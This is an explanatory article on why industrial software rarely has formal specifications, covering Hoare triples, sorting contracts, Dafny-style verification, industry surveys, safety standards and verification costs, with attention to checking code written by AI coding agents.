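# Why industrial software rarely has formal specifications, and what that means for assuring AI-written programs

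## What is a formal specification, and what does a verifier do with it?

A formal specification states what a program must do, in a language with a precise meaning that a machine can check. Formal verification is a machine-checked proof that a program meets its specification on all the inputs the specification covers. The idea goes back to the 1960s, and engineers have since verified a compiler, an operating-system microkernel and a good deal of cryptographic code. But most industrial software has no formal specification. Its makers describe what they want in ordinary prose, if they write it down at all, and learn whether they got it from tests, code review and user complaints.

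The gap has become more pressing with coding agents, AI systems that write, run and revise code over many steps with little human input. Their users often accept the result with little or no review, and Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, concludes that formal specifications are in that case the only check that scales. Proofs could in principle replace human review. But a proof of correctness shows only that a program meets its specification, so its value depends heavily on what the specification contains.

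### What a sorting routine has to do

Sorting a list of numbers into ascending order is one of the best-understood problems in computing, so a routine that does it should be an easy case.

The specification for a routine is usually a contract, made up of a precondition that must hold before the code runs and a postcondition that the code must then make true. Sorting needs almost no precondition, since any list of numbers will do. The obvious candidate for the postcondition is "the output is ordered", meaning that no entry is larger than the one after it.

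A program that discards its input and returns the empty list satisfies this postcondition, because an empty list has no entries out of order. The course notes *Week 9*, which specify and prove a sort in the proof assistant Lean, include this case. *Another classic mis-specification*, a University of Washington lecture slide, has a variant that overwrites the array with 1, 2, 3 and so on, which also leaves it in order.

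The fix is to add the condition that the output is a rearrangement of the input, with the same entries, each appearing as many times as before. This condition is also insufficient on its own, because a routine that returns its input unchanged satisfies it. Together, the two conditions allow exactly one output for any list of numbers. They can allow more than one for customer records sorted by surname, since two customers named Smith may come out in either order. A caller who needs entries with the same surname to keep their original order (a "stable" sort) has to specify that separately.

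A specification is sound if it accepts every correct behaviour, and complete if it rejects every incorrect one. "The output is ordered" is sound but badly incomplete. It is vacuous, meaning so weak that a useless or wrong program satisfies it. "Each entry is strictly smaller than the next" is unsound, because it rejects the right answer for every list that contains the same number twice.

The standard notation for all this comes from Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, a paper of 1969. In its modern form a claim about a program is a triple:

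{P} C {Q}

Here P is the precondition, C the program and Q the postcondition. The triple is true if, whenever C starts in a state where P holds and C finishes, Q holds at the end. Because this only covers runs that finish, a program that loops forever satisfies every triple. For this reason Gordon (2016), in *Background reading on Hoare Logic*, distinguishes partial correctness, which the triple expresses, from total correctness, which also requires the program to terminate.

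In his textbook, Gordon also works through the sorting example, for a program that sorts the first N entries of an array A in place. He needs three attempts to specify it, even though sorting is a familiar problem. His first version requires only that the first N entries end up in order, so a program can satisfy it by filling them with zeros. His second adds that the entries must be a rearrangement of the original ones, but the one-line program `N := 1` satisfies this too, because it leaves the array unchanged and a single entry is always in order. The third version, which he accepts, also requires N to keep its original value.

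### The range from prose to domain-specific languages

A contract is one of several ways to write down what a program should do. Lahiri places the machine-checkable ones on a range from tests, through run-time contracts and logical contracts, to domain-specific languages. Ordinary prose is less formal than any of these, and models of a system's design don't fit neatly on the range.

| Form | For a sorting routine | What it pins down | How anyone checks it |
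|---|---|---|---|
| Prose requirement | "Sort the list in ascending order" | Whatever writer and reader both take it to mean | People read and discuss it |
| Test | Given 3, 1, 2 the routine must return 1, 2, 3 | The answer on the listed inputs | Run the program on them |
| Run-time contract | A line at the end of the routine that tests whether the output is an ordered rearrangement | Each call that actually happens | The program evaluates the condition as it runs |
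| Logical contract | For every list, the output is an ordered rearrangement of it | Every input the precondition admits | A verifier proves it before the program runs |
| Design model | The steps that machines sharing a large sort may take, and what must stay true throughout | The design, though not the code | A model checker explores the possible states |
| Domain-specific language | A full description in a notation made for the task | The whole behaviour, within that kind of task | A compiler generates the program from it |

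Instructions written in prose leave out details without the writer or the reader noticing. Lahiri gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list of integers. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, one reader keeps a single 2 and another removes both 2s, and each has followed the instruction.

A test settles such a question for one input. It needs a test oracle, which decides whether the output is right. In the table, the oracle is the expected list 1, 2, 3. An oracle can also be a reference implementation, an existing program whose behaviour people treat as the standard, so that a new sort passes if it gives the same output as the old one. Lahiri counts even a single test as a partial formal specification, since a machine can check it. By that definition, nearly all industrial software has some formal specification. People who complain that industry lacks formal specifications mean general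 statements that cover every input of some kind, not just a list of examples.

The same text can serve as both a run-time contract and a logical contract. AdaCore's *Applying SPARK in Practice* is a guide to SPARK, a subset of the Ada programming language designed for proof. An engineer using SPARK can compile a contract into the program as a check or give it to a prover. The run-time check takes computing time and catches a violation only when it happens, possibly while a customer is using the program, whereas a proof rules out violations in advance. Logical contracts can also state things that no running program could test, such as a claim about all integers.

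Contracts often also include invariants, which are conditions that must hold at every point, or every visible point, of a program's run. For example, an invariant might require a phone's contact list to be in alphabetical order between operations.

Engineers use design models because contracts are awkward for behaviour that unfolds over time. AdaCore concedes that properties of whole execution traces may not fit easily into contracts. TLA+, a language created by Leslie Lamport, describes a system by its possible starting states and the steps it may take from each. If twenty machines share the sorting of a very large file, an engineer can write in TLA+ that no record is ever lost in transit and that the job eventually finishes. A model checker then explores the reachable states and, if it finds a violation, prints the steps that led there. Once the model exists, this takes little human guidance.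 However, the number of states grows very quickly with the number of machines and records, so in practice the check often covers only a small case, such as three machines and five records. A correct model also doesn't guarantee that the code follows it.

A description in a domain-specific language is complete enough that nobody has to write the program separately. In SQL, the language of databases, a programmer writes `ORDER BY surname`, and the database picks a sorting method and runs it, though without any proof that the result is correct. Lahiri's example, a system named 3DGen, does provide proofs. AI agents translate the prose of internet standards into a notation for data formats, and a compiler turns the result into provably correct parsers, the code that reads incoming data. The system has done this for 20 standard network formats. The approach depends on a narrow task for which somebody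 has already built a notation and a compiler.

### From code and contract to logical conditions

*Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (Brugger, Denis and Müller, 2025) defines deductive verification as proof that an implementation conforms to its formal specification, and distinguishes it from model checking. Deductive verification uses two kinds of tools. Automated verifiers such as Dafny and Verus construct the proof themselves, using annotations the programmer adds to the code. In proof assistants such as Lean, Rocq and Isabelle, a person builds the proof interactively and the machine checks it.

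What an automated verifier does is easiest to see on a particular program. Insertion sort builds its output one number at a time, by putting each new number in its place in a list that is already in order:

```
sort(xs):
    result := []
    i := 0
    while i < length(xs):
        result := insert(xs[i], result)
        i := i + 1
    return result
```

The contract of `sort` is the two-part postcondition above. The contract of the helper `insert` has the precondition that the list it receives is ordered. Its postcondition is that the list it returns is ordered and is a rearrangement of the old list with the new number added.

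Before anything else, someone has to annotate the loop. No verifier can know in advance how many times a loop will run, so it needs a loop invariant, a condition that holds when the loop begins and again after every pass. A suitable one here is:

> `i` is between 0 and the length of `xs`, and `result` is a sorted rearrangement of the first `i` entries of `xs`.

A component that Gordon calls the verification condition generator then turns the annotated program into plain logic, working backwards from what has to be true at the end. Consider the line `i := i + 1`. If the invariant has to hold of `i` after this line, it has to hold of `i + 1` before it. So the generator writes `i + 1` for `i` throughout the formula and discards the line. This is Hoare's rule for assignment, and with similar rules for loops and branches it gets rid of the program entirely. At the call to `insert` the generator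 demands a proof of the precondition and in return lets the proof assume the postcondition. What remains is a handful of claims about lists and numbers:

1. The empty list is ordered and is a rearrangement of the first 0 entries of `xs`. (The invariant holds at the start.)
2. If the invariant holds and `i` is less than the length of `xs`, then `result` is ordered. (The call to `insert` is legitimate.)
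3. Under the same assumptions, any ordered list that rearranges `result` with `xs[i]` added is an ordered rearrangement of the first `i + 1` entries, and `i + 1` is at most the length of `xs`. (One more pass preserves the invariant.)
4. If the invariant holds and `i` is not less than the length of `xs`, then `result` is an ordered rearrangement of the whole of `xs`. (The postcondition holds at the end.)

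The verifier adds some claims that nobody wrote down. The read of `xs[i]` must stay inside the list. The length of `xs` minus `i` must shrink on each pass without falling below zero, which guarantees that the loop ends. According to the introductory guide to Dafny, the tool proves the absence of run-time errors and termination as well as the user's own annotations.

To prove the claims, an automated verifier passes the negation of each one to an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that would make a formula true. If the solver establishes that no values satisfy the negation, the claim holds for all inputs. According to Instituto Superior Técnico's *Software Specification*, Dafny first translates the program into an intermediate language, Boogie, where the claims are generated, and an external solver or prover then checks them.

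Solvers also fail, and Gordon reminds his students that no procedure can decide every mathematical statement. A failed proof does not show that the program is wrong. An article from the Dafny project, which works through a routine for integer square roots, gives three possible causes: the specification is wrong, the code is wrong, or an annotation is missing. In that example both the code and the specification are right, and the proof succeeds once the programmer adds one invariant. Likewise, if "is a rearrangement of the first `i` entries" is deleted from the sort's loop invariant, the proof fails even though the program is still correct.

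In a proof assistant, a person supplies the proof that the solver would otherwise have to find. *Week 9* does this for insertion sort. It defines a sort as correct if, for every list, the output is ordered and is a rearrangement of the input. It then proves that inserting a number into an ordered list gives an ordered list, and that the new list contains exactly the old entries plus that number. The correctness of the whole sort follows in a few lines. Finding such a proof may take ingenuity, but checking it is mechanical, so one can trust the result without trusting the person or program that produced it.

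Gordon describes generating the conditions as purely mechanical, but annotating the program and proving the conditions as problems of artificial intelligence. In 2016, this meant a human expert had to help. Language models now do some of that work, and mistakes in it are fairly harmless, because a false loop invariant makes the proof fail and somebody notices. A contract that is too weak, however, makes the proof easier. If the postcondition of `sort` is only "the output is ordered", a program that returns the empty list passes verification immediately, because the solver only has to prove that the empty list is ordered.

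A weak contract can also make it impossible to verify the code that calls a routine. When Dafny verifies code that calls a method, it uses only the method's contract, not its body. The guide shows this with a method for absolute values whose postcondition is only that the result is at least zero. The body is correct, but Dafny cannot prove in the caller that the absolute value of 3 is 3, because a method that always returned 0 would meet the same contract. Likewise, if the contract of `insert` guaranteed only an ordered list, it would be too weak to prove `sort` correct.

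### What the proof leaves open

A verifier checks a program against a contract. Validation is the separate task of checking that a specification, or a program, is what its users want. Suppose a company sorts its customers by name and defines "smaller" by the numeric codes that computers assign to letters. Capitals have lower codes than small letters, so "Zimmer" comes before "de Vries". A team could prove the routine correct under this definition and still get complaints about the order.

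In 1969, Hoare wrote that the most important thing for a program to accomplish is what its user intends. He offered his proof method for cases where "these intentions can be described rigorously" and the compiler and hardware behave as the proof assumes. Lahiri likewise argues that only the user can judge whether a specification is correct. One can make the user's job easier and test a specification on examples, but no proof can replace that judgement.

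A generic property is one that users want of almost any program, whatever its purpose, such as not crashing or not reading outside its memory. A functional specification is a formal specification of the results a program must produce. In a sorting program, for example, `xs[i]` must stay inside the list. This is a generic property, and one could require it of a payroll system in the same words. The requirement that the output be an ordered rearrangement of the input belongs to the functional specification, because it is specific to sorting. Testers can look for violations of generic properties without knowing what a program is for, using a fuzzing harness, a small program that feeds generated inputs to a piece of software and checks for crashes.

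AdaCore's guidance for SPARK defines a series of levels based on this difference. At the Silver level, the engineer proves the absence of run-time errors such as division by zero and buffer overflow. Gold adds proof of selected integrity properties, for instance that some piece of data always stays consistent. At Platinum, the contracts cover the full functional requirements, which AdaCore describes as rare and usually confined to small parts of an application. All three levels use the same tool with the same settings, and differ in how much the engineers have written in the contracts. Even Silver often requires some preconditions and loop invariants for the prover to succeed.

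Gordon's examples include the triple {P} C {true}, which holds for every precondition P and every program C because its postcondition is always true. Giving a verifier no postcondition amounts to giving it this one. The verifier can still run its generic checks, so Lahiri's statement that verification tools "remain idle" without specifications is slightly too strong, but it has no functional claim to prove. Given insertion sort without its contract, it can prove that every read stays inside the list and that the loop ends, but it can prove the same of the routine that returns the empty list.

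## How common are formal specifications in industry, and which sectors require them?

Nobody knows what share of industrial software has a formal specification, because most commercial code is private and companies have little reason to announce that they never wrote one. *Contracts in Practice* (Estler, Furia and colleagues, 2012) describes it as well known that the overwhelming majority of software has no formal specification, but it cites another paper for this and gives no figure.

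Formal specifications appear to be rare outside a few sectors, and even within those sectors they tend to cover one component or one property of a product. The evidence is indirect and patchy, but fairly consistent. It comes from surveys of engineers, counts of contracts in open-source code, and accounts from companies that write formal specifications.

### Surveys of formal methods users

The surveys cover "formal methods", an umbrella term for mathematically rigorous ways of specifying, designing and verifying software and hardware, so it is hard to tell from them how common formal specification is. In *The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods*, Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol (2020) gave respondents a definition but still found at least four different ones in the comments. Some experts counted only work that rests on full mathematical proof. Others included type checking and assertions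 in code, which Garavel and colleagues also count as formal methods. By the broader definition, most programmers use formal methods every day, though few have ever formally specified what their programs should do.

Woodcock, Larsen and colleagues (2009), in *Verification and Formal Methods*, collected data on 54 industrial projects (later papers put the total at 62). People who had worked on the projects filled in questionnaires for 48 of them, and the literature supplied the other 6. Every project got into the sample because Woodcock and colleagues already knew that it had used formal methods. They call the sample "highly biased" themselves, and it can't show how often companies use formal methods. It does give some idea of who the users were:

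- Transport accounted for 26% of the projects and finance for 22%, followed by defence (14%), telecommunications (10%) and office administration (10%).
- Certification standards applied to 34% of the projects. The most common was IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, at 10%.
- The share of projects using model checking rose from 14% in the 1990s to 59% in the following decade. Use of proof fell from 33% to 22%, although this change was not statistically significant.

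Finance ranked second, so formal methods are not used only where software can kill people. If the answers on certification are complete, about two thirds of the teams chose formal methods without having a standard to meet. Model checking also grew, and because engineers often use model checkers on a design and write the code separately, more of the specifications may describe designs rather than code.

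Gleirscher and Marmsoler (2020), in *Formal Methods in Dependable Systems Engineering*, surveyed people instead of projects. Between August 2017 and March 2019, they advertised an online questionnaire in LinkedIn groups, mailing lists and newsletters, several of them devoted to safety standards or formal methods, and personally invited more than 30 people. They got 216 responses, 180 of them from people who had applied formal methods. Among them, 72% reported academic use and 50% reported use in practice as an engineer or consultant, with some overlap.

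Gleirscher and Marmsoler estimate that their advertisements could have reached up to 20,000 people, which gives a response rate of 1 to 2%. They assume that 1% of the world's 23 million software practitioners, or 230,000 people, work on mission-critical systems. The survey covers at most 0.1% of that population, and the low coverage matters more because the sample isn't random. The other 99% of practitioners, who write ordinary business and consumer software, are outside the target population, so even a full response would have provided no data on them.

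In this survey, Gleirscher and Marmsoler asked people why they used formal methods. Private interest was the main motive, and regulatory authorities played only a minor role.

In June 2020, Garavel and colleagues invited 170 experts to take a survey on formal methods. They started from people who had chaired or spoken at a conference on formal methods for industrial critical systems, then added other leading names. Of those invited, 130 answered, including three winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. These experts have spent much of their careers on formal methods, yet only 3.1% called the impact on industrial software development a success, while 63.8% called it a partial success, 29.2% a partial failure and 2.3% a failure. When asked whether formal methods are ready for extensive use in industry, 67.7% answered "only to a limited extent" and 26.9% answered yes.

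Forty of the comments on impact made roughly the same complaint, that industry uses formal methods too little and often not where they would do the most good. A few suggested that some use goes unnoticed, because some companies keep their work secret and, as one expert remarked, a successful formal-methods tool usually gets a new name. The public record is therefore probably incomplete. But the unrecorded use would have to be large to change the overall conclusion, and experts this well connected would probably hear about it.

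*Reality Check on Formal Methods in Industry* (Chiari, Camilli and colleagues, 2025), the newest and smallest of these studies, interviewed seven engineers who use Dezyne, a commercial tool for embedded software. Engineers describe how components behave and which messages they exchange, and Dezyne model-checks the description and then generates C or C++ code from it. The vendor's management selected the candidates, and one of the paper's authors works for the vendor, so unhappy customers were unlikely to be interviewed. The interviews can still show how widely formal specification is used inside a company that has adopted it. One engineer said that "Critical subsystems are built with Dezyne", so presumably the rest of the product is not. Five of the seven also thought that one can assess the quality of a complex system without formal methods, compared with 42% of the experts in 2020.

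All of these surveys recruited mainly among people who already knew formal methods. Estimating how common formal specifications are would require drawing a random sample of software projects and checking each for specifications. Doing this for commercial software would require access to a lot of private code, but it is feasible for open-source software, and several groups have done something close to it.

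### Counts of contracts in open-source code

Researchers can count contracts directly in source code, without surveying anyone. Estler and colleagues studied 21 projects in Eiffel, C# and Java and found that in most of them more than 33% of routines and classes had some contract. This rate doesn't apply to software in general, because they deliberately picked projects that use contracts and required at least 5% of program elements to have one. Of the 44 Java projects they looked at that officially used the Java Modeling Language, a notation for writing contracts in comments, only 6 had enough contracts and enough revisions to qualify.

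At least six of the 21 qualifying projects are tools for testing or verifying programs, including Dafny. This suggests that people who are enthusiastic about contracts are often the ones who build tools for them.

In *Contract Usage and Evolution in Android Mobile Applications*, Ferreira, Mendes and Ferreira (2024) studied 2,390 open-source apps from F-Droid, an alternative app store, without making any such selection. The apps contain about 52 million lines of Java and Kotlin. Neither language has a standard notation for contracts, so the researchers searched for 248 constructs that can express them. They defined contracts broadly, counting notes that a parameter must not be null (an empty reference) and exceptions that a routine throws after checking its input. They even counted the exception a routine throws when it doesn't support an operation, reasoning that this is a precondition no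 caller can meet.

Even by this definition, most of the apps did not specify contracts. Those that did generally kept them in later versions, but the number of methods grew faster than the number of contracts, so coverage fell as the apps grew. Estler and colleagues had found that coverage stayed stable over time, which may be because the projects they studied were more committed to using contracts.

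Ferreira and colleagues also summarise earlier studies. Dietrich and colleagues examined 176 popular Java projects, mainly libraries, and found that the majority made no significant use of contracts. Preconditions were more common than postconditions. The libraries that Java programmers use for writing contracts encourage this by providing ready-made checks on a routine's arguments but nothing comparable for its results. Studies of C#, Eiffel and Java projects found that a large share of contracts only check for null, and a study of 185 Apache Java projects found the same for assertions.

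For verification, the kind of contract matters more than how common contracts are. If a programmer gives `sort` only the precondition that the list must not be null, an automated count records `sort` as a routine with a contract, even though the contract doesn't restrict the output. Contracts are already rare, and only a minority of them appear to specify anything about what the program is meant to do.

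Some contracts that programmers write have no effect when the program runs. Java disables its built-in assertions by default, as Ferreira and colleagues point out, and a programmer who doesn't know this may believe the program is checking conditions it never evaluates.

A type annotation is about the least that a developer could specify. In Python, for example, it might state that a parameter is a whole number. Ferreira and colleagues cite a study of 9,655 Python projects in which developers had annotated fewer than 10% of the elements they could have, though the share was growing.

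Spec-driven development has recently produced large numbers of a different kind of specification file. In this practice, a programmer writes down what the software should do, often with an AI tool's help, before an AI tool writes the code. *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (2026) reports 36,890 specification files in 266 repositories on GitHub, the largest host of open-source code. One tool, OpenSpec, accounts for 78.4% of them and produced 6,562 in its busiest month. Almost all the files came from a search for the name `spec.md`, where `.md` stands for Markdown, a format for ordinary text with headings and lists. A programmer could put a formal contract in such a file, but the format neither makes the contents precise nor lets a machine check them. The count is therefore evidence that more programmers are writing down their intentions in prose, not that formal specification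 is catching on.

Open-source code is an imperfect stand-in for industrial code. The control software of a tram needs a specification more than a hobbyist's Android app does, but it is not available in open-source repositories such as F-Droid. For such software, researchers have to rely on reports from companies and their academic partners.

### What the specifications cover where they exist

ter Beek, Chapman and colleagues, in *Formal Methods in Industry* (2024), have compiled the broadest recent collection of such reports. The authors want universities to teach more formal methods, and two of them work for companies whose successes the paper describes. It is a selection of things that went well, and it can't show how many attempts failed. But the cases are specific enough to see what each specification covers.

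| Case | What the specification covers | How much of the product this is |
|---|---|---|
| Train protection on the RER A line in Paris | Conditions for the safe movement of trains | One safety system on the line |
| ACAS X, an aircraft collision avoidance system | The logic that decides which manoeuvre to advise | One algorithm on board |
| The AAMP7 microprocessor | Separation of data with different security classifications | One property of the chip |
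| s2n-bignum, a cryptographic library | Exact results of arithmetic on very large numbers, and resistance to timing attacks | A whole library, used as a small part of larger systems |
| Lithography machines at ASML | Permitted sequences of events and messages | Many control components, without the end-to-end behaviour |
| Boot code of Amazon's servers | Memory safety and type safety | The first stage of start-up, and generic properties only |
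| Amazon's S3 storage service | Every reader sees the latest version of an object | One property of the service |

Railways have the longest record of using formal specifications. Engineers used the B method to develop several well-known systems, including the train control for the driverless Line 14 of the Paris Metro. An engineer using B starts with an abstract statement of what the system must guarantee, such as that two trains never occupy the same stretch of track. The engineer then adds detail in steps until the description can be translated into code, proving at each step that the new version still satisfies the previous one. Alstom's U400 system, which runs on about 100 metro lines, has been analyzed in B at the system level. Other railway companies use formal rules to check data, such as the recorded positions of signals, or to verify interlockings, the logic that stops signals and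 points from setting up conflicting routes.

Railway safety suits formal specification because much of it comes down to keeping trains apart. That reason doesn't apply to passenger information screens or ticket machines, and none of the railway cases covers them. Even in this sector, much of the work is academic. Ter Beek and colleagues cite a review of 328 papers on formal methods for railways from 1989 to 2020, of which 79 involved industry.

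In aviation, many of the cases concern designs and algorithms. Researchers have used proof assistants and model checkers to check the rules air traffic systems use to detect and resolve conflicts, and the warning logic of collision avoidance systems. Model checking led NASA to change its design for automated air traffic control. Code is less prominent, though Dassault Aviation writes parts of its flight control software in Esterel, a language precise enough that programs written in it can be verified. Nobody claims to have a functional specification for all the software on an aircraft.

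Processor makers probably come closest to treating formal specification as routine. AMD, Arm, IBM and Intel have all used the theorem prover ACL2, and chip design tools come with standard languages for stating the properties a circuit should have. One reason is that every program running on a processor relies on its instruction set, a published account of what each instruction must do. Another is that a manufacturer can hardly patch a chip after shipping it. A design error in the chipset for Intel's Sandy Bridge processors cost an estimated $700 million. Processor makers also formally specify communication protocols inside the chip, particularly the rules that keep copies of the same data consistent. But most of these specifications also cover only part of the design, such as one block of the circuit, one protocol or, as with the AAMP7, one security policy.

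Like processor design, cryptography has an independent definition of the right answer. A routine for multiplying two very large numbers must return their product, however it is optimised for speed. The s2n-bignum library from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, has proofs of functional correctness for hand-optimised routines on several variants of ARM and Intel-type processors. These routines underpin billions of cryptographic operations a day. The library also resists attacks that infer secret keys from how long a calculation takes. The routines have complete functional specifications, but these cover only the arithmetic. Programs that call the library to secure a connection need their own specifications.

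ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print patterns onto microchips, uses formal models for control software ranging from low-level drivers to supervisory components. Engineers describe each component as a state machine, some with billions of states, and use a model checker to find problems such as deadlock, where two components wait for each other forever. The company then generates code from the checked models. ASML says its systems are currently too large and complex to verify all the properties it wants, including end-to-end ones. It covers some of the rest by monitoring the software during tests. Its customers probably care most that the machine prints patterns accurately, which depends on optics and mechanics as well as software.

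AWS has one of the better-documented formal verification programmes outside the safety-critical sectors, and its examples show that "verified" can mean very different things. For the first-stage boot code of its servers, AWS proved two generic properties, memory safety and type safety. For S3, its storage service, engineers used Dafny to specify consistency, which means that once somebody has written a new version of an object, every reader must get that version. They run the proofs automatically whenever the code changes, before the ordinary tests. S3 holds over 100 trillion objects, so consistency is very important in practice, but it is only one property and doesn't determine, for example, what S3 should charge or what its web page should show.

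AWS's Zelkova tool checks policies that customers write to control who may access which data, not AWS's own programs. These policies can interact in unexpected ways. Zelkova translates them into logical formulas, runs several SMT solvers on the formulas at once, and uses the first answer. It can establish, for instance, whether any request from outside a company could get through. By late 2022, Zelkova and the services built on it generated over a billion solver queries a day. Each query is about a customer's access rules, so the figure is weak evidence of how many programs have specifications, though it is sometimes cited to show how far formal methods have spread.

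Somebody still has to decide which access is acceptable for Zelkova to check. For customers who don't want to write that down formally, AWS offers a service that lists who can currently access their data, and customers mark each finding as intended or not. Ter Beek and colleagues regard this as a form of formal specification, since the answers gradually define what the customer wants.

AWS engineers have also written TLA+ models of several services since 2011, though these cover the designs and not the code. In 2024, AWS introduced a new authorization engine, which decides whether to allow each request and was written and verified in Dafny. It was meant to return the same results as its predecessor, so the old engine served as a reference implementation. The whole component had a functional specification partly because years of production use had already settled what it should do.

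A company can use formal specifications without its engineers noticing, as Motorola does. Motorola's engineers write requirements for mobile phones in a restricted form of English, a tool translates these into a formal model, and a model checker derives test cases from the model. The company works feature by feature, so each specification is partial. The process produces tests rather than a proof.

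A few small pieces of infrastructure do have a functional specification for nearly everything they do. The usual examples are the seL4 microkernel and the CompCert compiler, whose developers have published complete machine-checked proofs. *It's the Specification, Stupid!*, an opinion piece in Communications of the ACM, says that companies and researchers now verify complex processors, kernels and cryptographic libraries "almost routinely". It also says that formal verification is not widely used overall and that even the basic building blocks of software lack agreed specifications. These statements are compatible because the verified pieces are low-level components that many products share. Code specific to one product hardly appears among the published cases.

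### What the safety standards demand

The standards for aircraft, trains, cars and medical devices require a great deal of specification, but they allow it to be written in prose.

| Standard | Sector | Requirements the developer must document | Position on formal methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C, with its supplement DO-333 | Airborne software | Yes | Permitted, with rules for claiming credit for them |
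| EN 50128, replaced by EN 50716 in 2023 | Railways | Yes | Highly recommended by EN 50128 at the two highest safety levels |
| ISO 26262 | Road vehicles | Yes | Encouraged, not mandated |
| IEC 61508 | Industrial control, and a model for other sectors | Yes | Recommended, most strongly at the highest safety level |
| IEC 62304 | Medical device software | Yes | Not required |

A typical requirement might read, "The controller shall close the valve within 200 milliseconds of an overpressure signal." Under DO-178C, a developer has to refine each such requirement into more detailed ones and trace these to the code and to tests. For software whose failure could be catastrophic, the developer must also show that the tests based on the requirements exercise the code very thoroughly. If some code never runs in these tests, either a test is missing or the code does something that nobody asked for.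 Most software is developed with far less discipline. But the valve requirement is still an English sentence, so people have to judge whether it is clear, whether the code does what it says, and whether the tests are adequate. A verifier could not use it until somebody had defined "overpressure signal" and "close" in terms of the program's variables.

Developers can have software approved under DO-178C without ever writing a formal specification. Its supplement, DO-333, applies only when a developer chooses to use formal methods, and sets out when a proof can replace some of the reviews and tests that DO-178C otherwise requires. ter Beek and colleagues cite both documents, among others, when they call formal methods "an expected and required part" of developing safety-critical air and space systems, which is too strong a reading of these two standards. The experts surveyed in 2020 don't seem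 to have thought of formal methods as compulsory either, since 46.9% of them said that poor integration into standard certification processes limits adoption.

EN 50128, which grades railway software by safety integrity level, recommends formal methods more strongly. It "highly recommends" them for design and verification at the two highest levels, where the tolerable rate of dangerous failures is between one in ten million and one in a billion per hour. This means that a developer who does not use them has to justify the alternative. The standard does not make formal methods mandatory, but it gives a signalling company a reason to think about them at the start of a project. It has also created a market for tools; ter Beek and colleagues list several that are certified for use under the standard at the highest level, including two for validating railway data.

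According to ter Beek and colleagues, the automotive standard ISO 26262 encourages formal methods but does not mandate them. IEC 61508 has a graded scheme similar to the railway standard's. Under IEC 62304, manufacturers of medical device software must write traceable requirements and produce more documentation if the software could cause serious injury, but they can choose the notation.

Security certification has a stricter rule. Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of IT products, requires some formal specification at its top assurance level, but few products are submitted for that level. Every project in Woodcock and colleagues' sample used formal methods, yet Common Criteria applied to only 6% of them, and not necessarily at the top level.

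None of the five safety standards was written with coding agents in mind, and none makes approval depend on whether a human wrote the code. Their rules about tools presumably apply to coding agents, though. DO-178C requires developers to qualify a tool, meaning show with evidence that it is reliable, if it replaces a required activity and nobody checks its output. The railway standard puts tools whose output ends up in the running program in its strictest class. It is hard to see how a coding agent could qualify today, because the same instruction can produce different code on different runs and the supplier may replace the underlying model within months.

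It is more practical to give the agent no credit and to verify its output like any other code, with the same reviews and with tests traced to the requirements. Newer documents on AI and safety mostly address AI inside the product rather than AI that writes code. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers vehicles that contain AI, for example to recognise pedestrians. When ter Beek and colleagues mention AI-based systems as a challenge for the railway standards, they also mean AI inside the product.

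A manufacturer could therefore use a coding agent to write the software for an infusion pump and seek approval for it without a formal specification. It would need complete requirements in prose and people to check the agent's code against them.

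## Why do companies seldom pay for formal specifications?

The main safety standards accept requirements in prose, so a company that writes a formal specification usually does so by choice and has to justify the expense. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that few companies write one because, for most systems, the expected cost of the bugs is lower than the expected cost of the proofs that would eliminate them. Users also bear much of the cost of bugs, which gives developers even less reason to pay for prevention.

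His argument is about proofs, but it also applies to specifications. A formal specification has some uses without a proof (Motorola generates tests from them), but the main reason to write one is to prove something about the code. Most companies therefore probably decide whether to pay for both together.

### What practitioners say about cost

The interview study by Brugger and colleagues, published in October 2025, is the most detailed source on how practitioners see paying for formal specifications. They interviewed 30 people about deductive verification for roughly an hour each, and analysed 29 of the interviews because one person lacked relevant experience. Of the 30, 21 worked in universities or the public sector and 9 in companies. But 27 of the interviews covered at least one industrial project, so the study mostly records academics talking about work done in or with companies.

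More than half of the interviewees help develop the tools they use. Their complaints about the cost of verification are more credible because they have good reason to like it. The study includes no interviews with managers who considered verification and rejected it.

Of the 29 people interviewed, 22 named criticality, meaning roughly how much harm a failure would do, as a key criterion for when verification is useful. Eight mentioned how many people use the code. Ten said the cost relative to the benefit was a barrier, and one of them called verification "ridiculously expensive". Four said that the proofs have to be maintainable, which favours code that doesn't change much. Eleven wanted well-defined requirements, which is a separate problem from cost. The interviews were semi-structured, so these numbers count only the people who raised each point. The 19 who didn't bring up cost against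 benefit may well agree with the 10 who did.

An older survey from US aerospace seems to rank cost much lower. *Survey on the Barriers to the Industrial Adoption of Formal Methods*, released in 2013, covers 31 people at nine organisations, including Boeing, NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration. The organisers called it informal and picked people with a known interest in formal methods or experience of them. Education was the most common type of barrier, with 27 responses, followed by tools with 20 and the "industrial environment" (such as staff changes, contracts and schedules) with 16. Only five responses were about formal analysis being too expensive or too risky.

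However, many of the other barriers are also financial. Training engineers costs money, and so does working with tools that don't fit together. According to seven responses, decision makers don't see the advantage over testing, so they doubt what the money would buy. The survey also concludes that a decision at the top of an organisation could overcome most of the non-technical barriers. That may be right, but somebody has to persuade the people at the top, and six of Brugger and colleagues' interviewees found it hard to convince non-experts that verification is worth it.

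### Writing, proving, maintaining and training

The cost of formal specifications has four parts: writing the specification, proving that the code meets it, updating the specification and proof as the code changes, and training people to do all this. Interviewees and survey respondents often treat these as a single cost, but they differ greatly in size, and AI doesn't reduce them equally.

The best public figures on formal specification and proof come from the seL4 microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls, among other things, which programs may use which memory. When the team completed the correctness proof in 2009, the kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly, according to *Proof Statistics*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4. The proof covered 7,500 lines of the C and took 200,000 lines of proof script. The abstract specification,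 which describes what the kernel must do but not how, had about 4,900 lines.

Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, break down the effort:

| Work | Effort |
|---|---|
| Designing and programming the kernel, including a prototype | 2.2 person-years |
| Writing the abstract specification | 4 person-months |
| Setting up a second, more detailed specification derived from the prototype | 3 person-months |
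| Proofs specific to seL4 | 11 person-years |
| General proof tools, frameworks and libraries | 9 person-years |

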